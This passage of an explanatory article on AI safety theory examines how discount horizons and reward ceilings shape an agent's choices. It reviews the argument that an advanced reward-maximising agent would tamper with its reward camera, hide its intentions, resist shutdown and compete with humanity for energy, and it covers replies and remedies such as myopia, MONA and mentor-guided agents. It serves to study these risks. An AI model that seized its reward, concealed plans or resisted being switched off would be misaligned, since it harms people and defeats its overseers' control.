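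*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned approximation of a universal mixture. It assumes that all probabilities add up to 1, and notes that extending its results to semimeasures would require choosing between the death and ignorance interpretations.

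## What do a reward ceiling and a limited horizon make an agent do?

The limits that keep an agent's value finite also determine what it will give up and for how long. Some of these effects can be calculated or proved from the definition of value, while others are predicted only informally, for very capable agents.

### Patience and indifference

The earlier choice between 0.5 per step now and 1 per step after a delay is one case of a general rule. An agent earning r per step will give up that reward for n steps to earn 1 on every later step if Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t is greater than r.

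The same ratio determines how the agent treats harm. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and can switch irreversibly to a plan that earns 1 for n steps and 0 forever after. The new plan is worth 1 − Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t, so the agent switches if less than a tenth of the discount weight remains when the rewards stop.

| Choice | γ = 0.95, any age | 1/(t(t+1)), age 100 | 1/(t(t+1)), age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
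| Longest wait it accepts when giving up 0.5 per step | 13 | 99 | 9,999 |
| Longest wait it accepts when giving up 0.9 per step | 2 | 11 | 1,111 |
| Shortest delay before ruin at which it takes the extra 0.1 per step | 45 | 901 | 90,001 |

By the Approximation Lemma, a disaster that begins H_t(ε) steps ahead can lower the agent's value by at most ε, so any sure gain larger than ε outweighs it. Under any summable discount, the total weight on later rewards shrinks to zero over time, so the agent will accept total ruin for a small gain if the ruin is far enough away. Harm to other people affects its choice only if it changes the agent's own rewards.

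### What is left to gain at the ceiling

When every reward is already 1, the agent can gain only by making the rewards more likely to continue. If there is a risk p at each step that all later rewards will be 0, the value under geometric weights is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γp). The table shows what the agent gains by cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million.

| Weights | Value at p = 10⁻⁶ | Value at p = 10⁻⁷ | Gain |
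|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 0.99998 | 0.999998 | 0.00002 |
| γ = 0.999999 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 1/(t(t+1)), age 100 | 0.9991 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 |
| 1/(t(t+1)), age 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The agent with γ = 0.95 wouldn't skip a single reward for this extra safety, because it would lose 0.05 by doing so. With γ = 0.999999, the agent would go without reward for nearly 300,000 steps to get it. These figures assume that the agent prefers continuing to stopping, which isn't true of an agent whose rewards are all negative.

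### The argument about reward tampering

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent has an incentive to take control of its reward signal. Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible.

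Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out the six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart is possible and cheap.
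5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment. The last two lead to a struggle for control, because people would try to switch off an agent that had seized its reward signal.

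A long horizon makes the fourth assumption more plausible. Suppose the agent receives 0.9 per step, loses one step's reward by running a test, and would receive 1 per step if it controlled the camera. The test is worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 9(1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is 47% for γ = 0.95 but about 0.0009% for γ = 0.999999. With the weights of the universal mixture, the agent with γ = 0.999999 would test a camera hypothesis whose shortest program was up to 16 bits longer than its rival's.

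The ceiling determines what the agent does once it controls the camera. An article in The Conversation predicts that it would never stop trying to raise the probability of a permanent reward of 1. More energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the agent would act to raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. That would add less than a millionth to its value, so the prediction holds only if the agent gives up almost no reward for the extra safety. At the ceiling it may give up none, since it has no other use for the energy.

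*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats tampering as the rational choice for an agent that seriously tries to maximise reward. It adds that the agent would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over.

None of this has been proved for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter write only that AIXI would "arguably" seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Two theorems show why the prediction can't always hold. AIXI can stop exploring when its rewards are good enough, so it might never try the piece of paper. And on some reference machines AIXI imitates a chosen policy, which could be harmless. The 35% in the title of Cohen's essay is a personal judgement, the sum of his own estimates for each route to survival.

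### Replies to the argument

One objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Training uses reward to select or reinforce behaviour, and the resulting system may aim only to do the things that were rewarded. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't plan their lives around that.

Cohen answers with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn during play what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. He expects such an agent to try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works. The reply is good for systems that must discover their goals as they act, but whether training extends the strategy to other tasks is an empirical question. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI,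 which maximises reward by definition.

Cohen accepts that the third assumption can fail. For a program that has only seen chess positions, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. He expects the assumption to hold more often for agents that need a detailed model of the real world anyway.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a broader family of arguments that advanced AI will seek power. Power may help with almost any goal, but an agent with several goals may decline to seek it when doing so would harm its other goals. Most people find money useful, for example, but few rob banks to get it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek power even if this meant disempowering humanity, and that the leading arguments don't show this. A pure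 reward maximiser has no other goal to restrain it, so this criticism bears mainly on whether anyone will build one.

Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research when asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. This suggests that the model understands the moral objection, but it is weak evidence about how a much more capable agent would act.

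Cohen himself found a gap in the argument. If an agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, no experiment can separate the two hypotheses. The agent should then maximise a weighted average of the rewards they predict. Because both predictions lie between 0 and 1, neither can swamp the other, and a capable agent might satisfy both by guarding a paper with a 1 on it while also improving the world. However, it can learn nothing more about its goal from rewards.

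### Short horizons as a remedy

Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or a deliberately short horizon, as one possible remedy, and raise concerns about it. A short horizon undermines the fourth assumption because an experiment then takes up a larger share of the agent's horizon. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's rewards. But if a physical clock ends the hour, the agent may gain by breaking the clock, so designers also have to consider how long that would take.

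He also designed a version in which the agent and its human operator share a sealed room. The agent counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves, which gives each session a fixed lifetime. It can still learn from earlier sessions, since a designer can choose the period an agent learns from separately from the period it cares about. However, the rest of the world benefits only through what the operator has understood.

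*MONA* (2025) proposes leaving people to judge the long-term effects of an agent's actions. At each step, the agent maximises only the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. It has no reason to begin a long scheme the overseer doesn't understand, because doing so earns no extra approval. It may still exploit flaws in the reward within a single step.

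A short horizon makes an agent less useful. A forum post on the same method, also called *MONA*, warns that an agent that doesn't plan might be "safe but overtly useless". The agent with γ = 0.95 also refuses good investments that take 14 steps to pay off and accepts ruin 45 steps away. Cohen expects many organisations to want long-term planners regardless. The article in The Conversation suggests that governments might ban long-term planners that use extensive computation in environments that include people.

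### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

A short horizon doesn't make exploration safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to it or become inaccessible to it. The title refers to the case where the event is the agent's destruction.

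The theorem covers every summable discount sequence but assumes that, in the long run, the agent's value in the true environment stays below 1 by some margin. This assumption is called No Heaven. Individual rewards may still reach 1 infinitely often. For example, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 on every second step and 0 otherwise keeps the value near ½.

An event counts as accessible if a program can recognise a kind of situation that occurs infinitely often and from which some computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε.

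The proof first shows that the agent must try every such plan infinitely often. Suppose it completed a plan only nine times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth completion and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Because the agent never completes the plan a tenth time, it acts the same way in both environments. Its value in the second environment therefore stays below 1, even when one more action would raise it to 1, which contradicts strong optimality. The proof starts with one-step plans and extends the result to longer ones a step at a time.

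If one of these plans is destructive, repeated trials are almost certain to destroy the agent. With a 1% risk per trial, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 trials and 0.004% after 1,000. The theorem doesn't establish how long the agent takes to make that many trials.

The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible to the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself. They recognise that this label is an interpretation, since nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself.

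They prove a similar theorem for weak asymptotic optimality, where the dangerous opportunity must recur on a positive share of all steps. They also state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in this way even if the No Heaven Assumption fails.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI can stop exploring. In a simplified example with γ = 0.9, action 0 always earns ½. Action 1 either earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never earns anything. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875, which is more than ½. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, it is 99% sure that action 1 will never earn anything. Another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. Another attempt could be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.99. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk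 is too great.

### Cautious alternatives

Researchers have tried several ways to make exploration safer. An agent can practise in a simulation, ask for help in unfamiliar situations, penalise risk, or take only actions that probably let it return to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

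If Mentee's horizon is bounded, its performance provably becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. This is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover an excellent plan that the mentor never tries. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The theorem guarantees only reward, so safe exploration still depends on a mentor who won't cause a disaster.

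Cohen, Catt and Hutter think that letting the mentor veto actions would be a better solution if the mentor could recognise every dangerous one. But they point out that a mentor may avoid causing a complicated disaster only by never thinking of it, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen described a different approach, in which a pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome predicted by any hypothesis that still fits its experience reasonably well. If the agent considers enough hypotheses, at least one will predict low reward for any radically new plan, so the agent avoids such plans. It therefore doesn't weigh the value of information in the usual way, which violates the second assumption of the tampering argument. At the time, Cohen was still struggling to make a practical version run efficiently.
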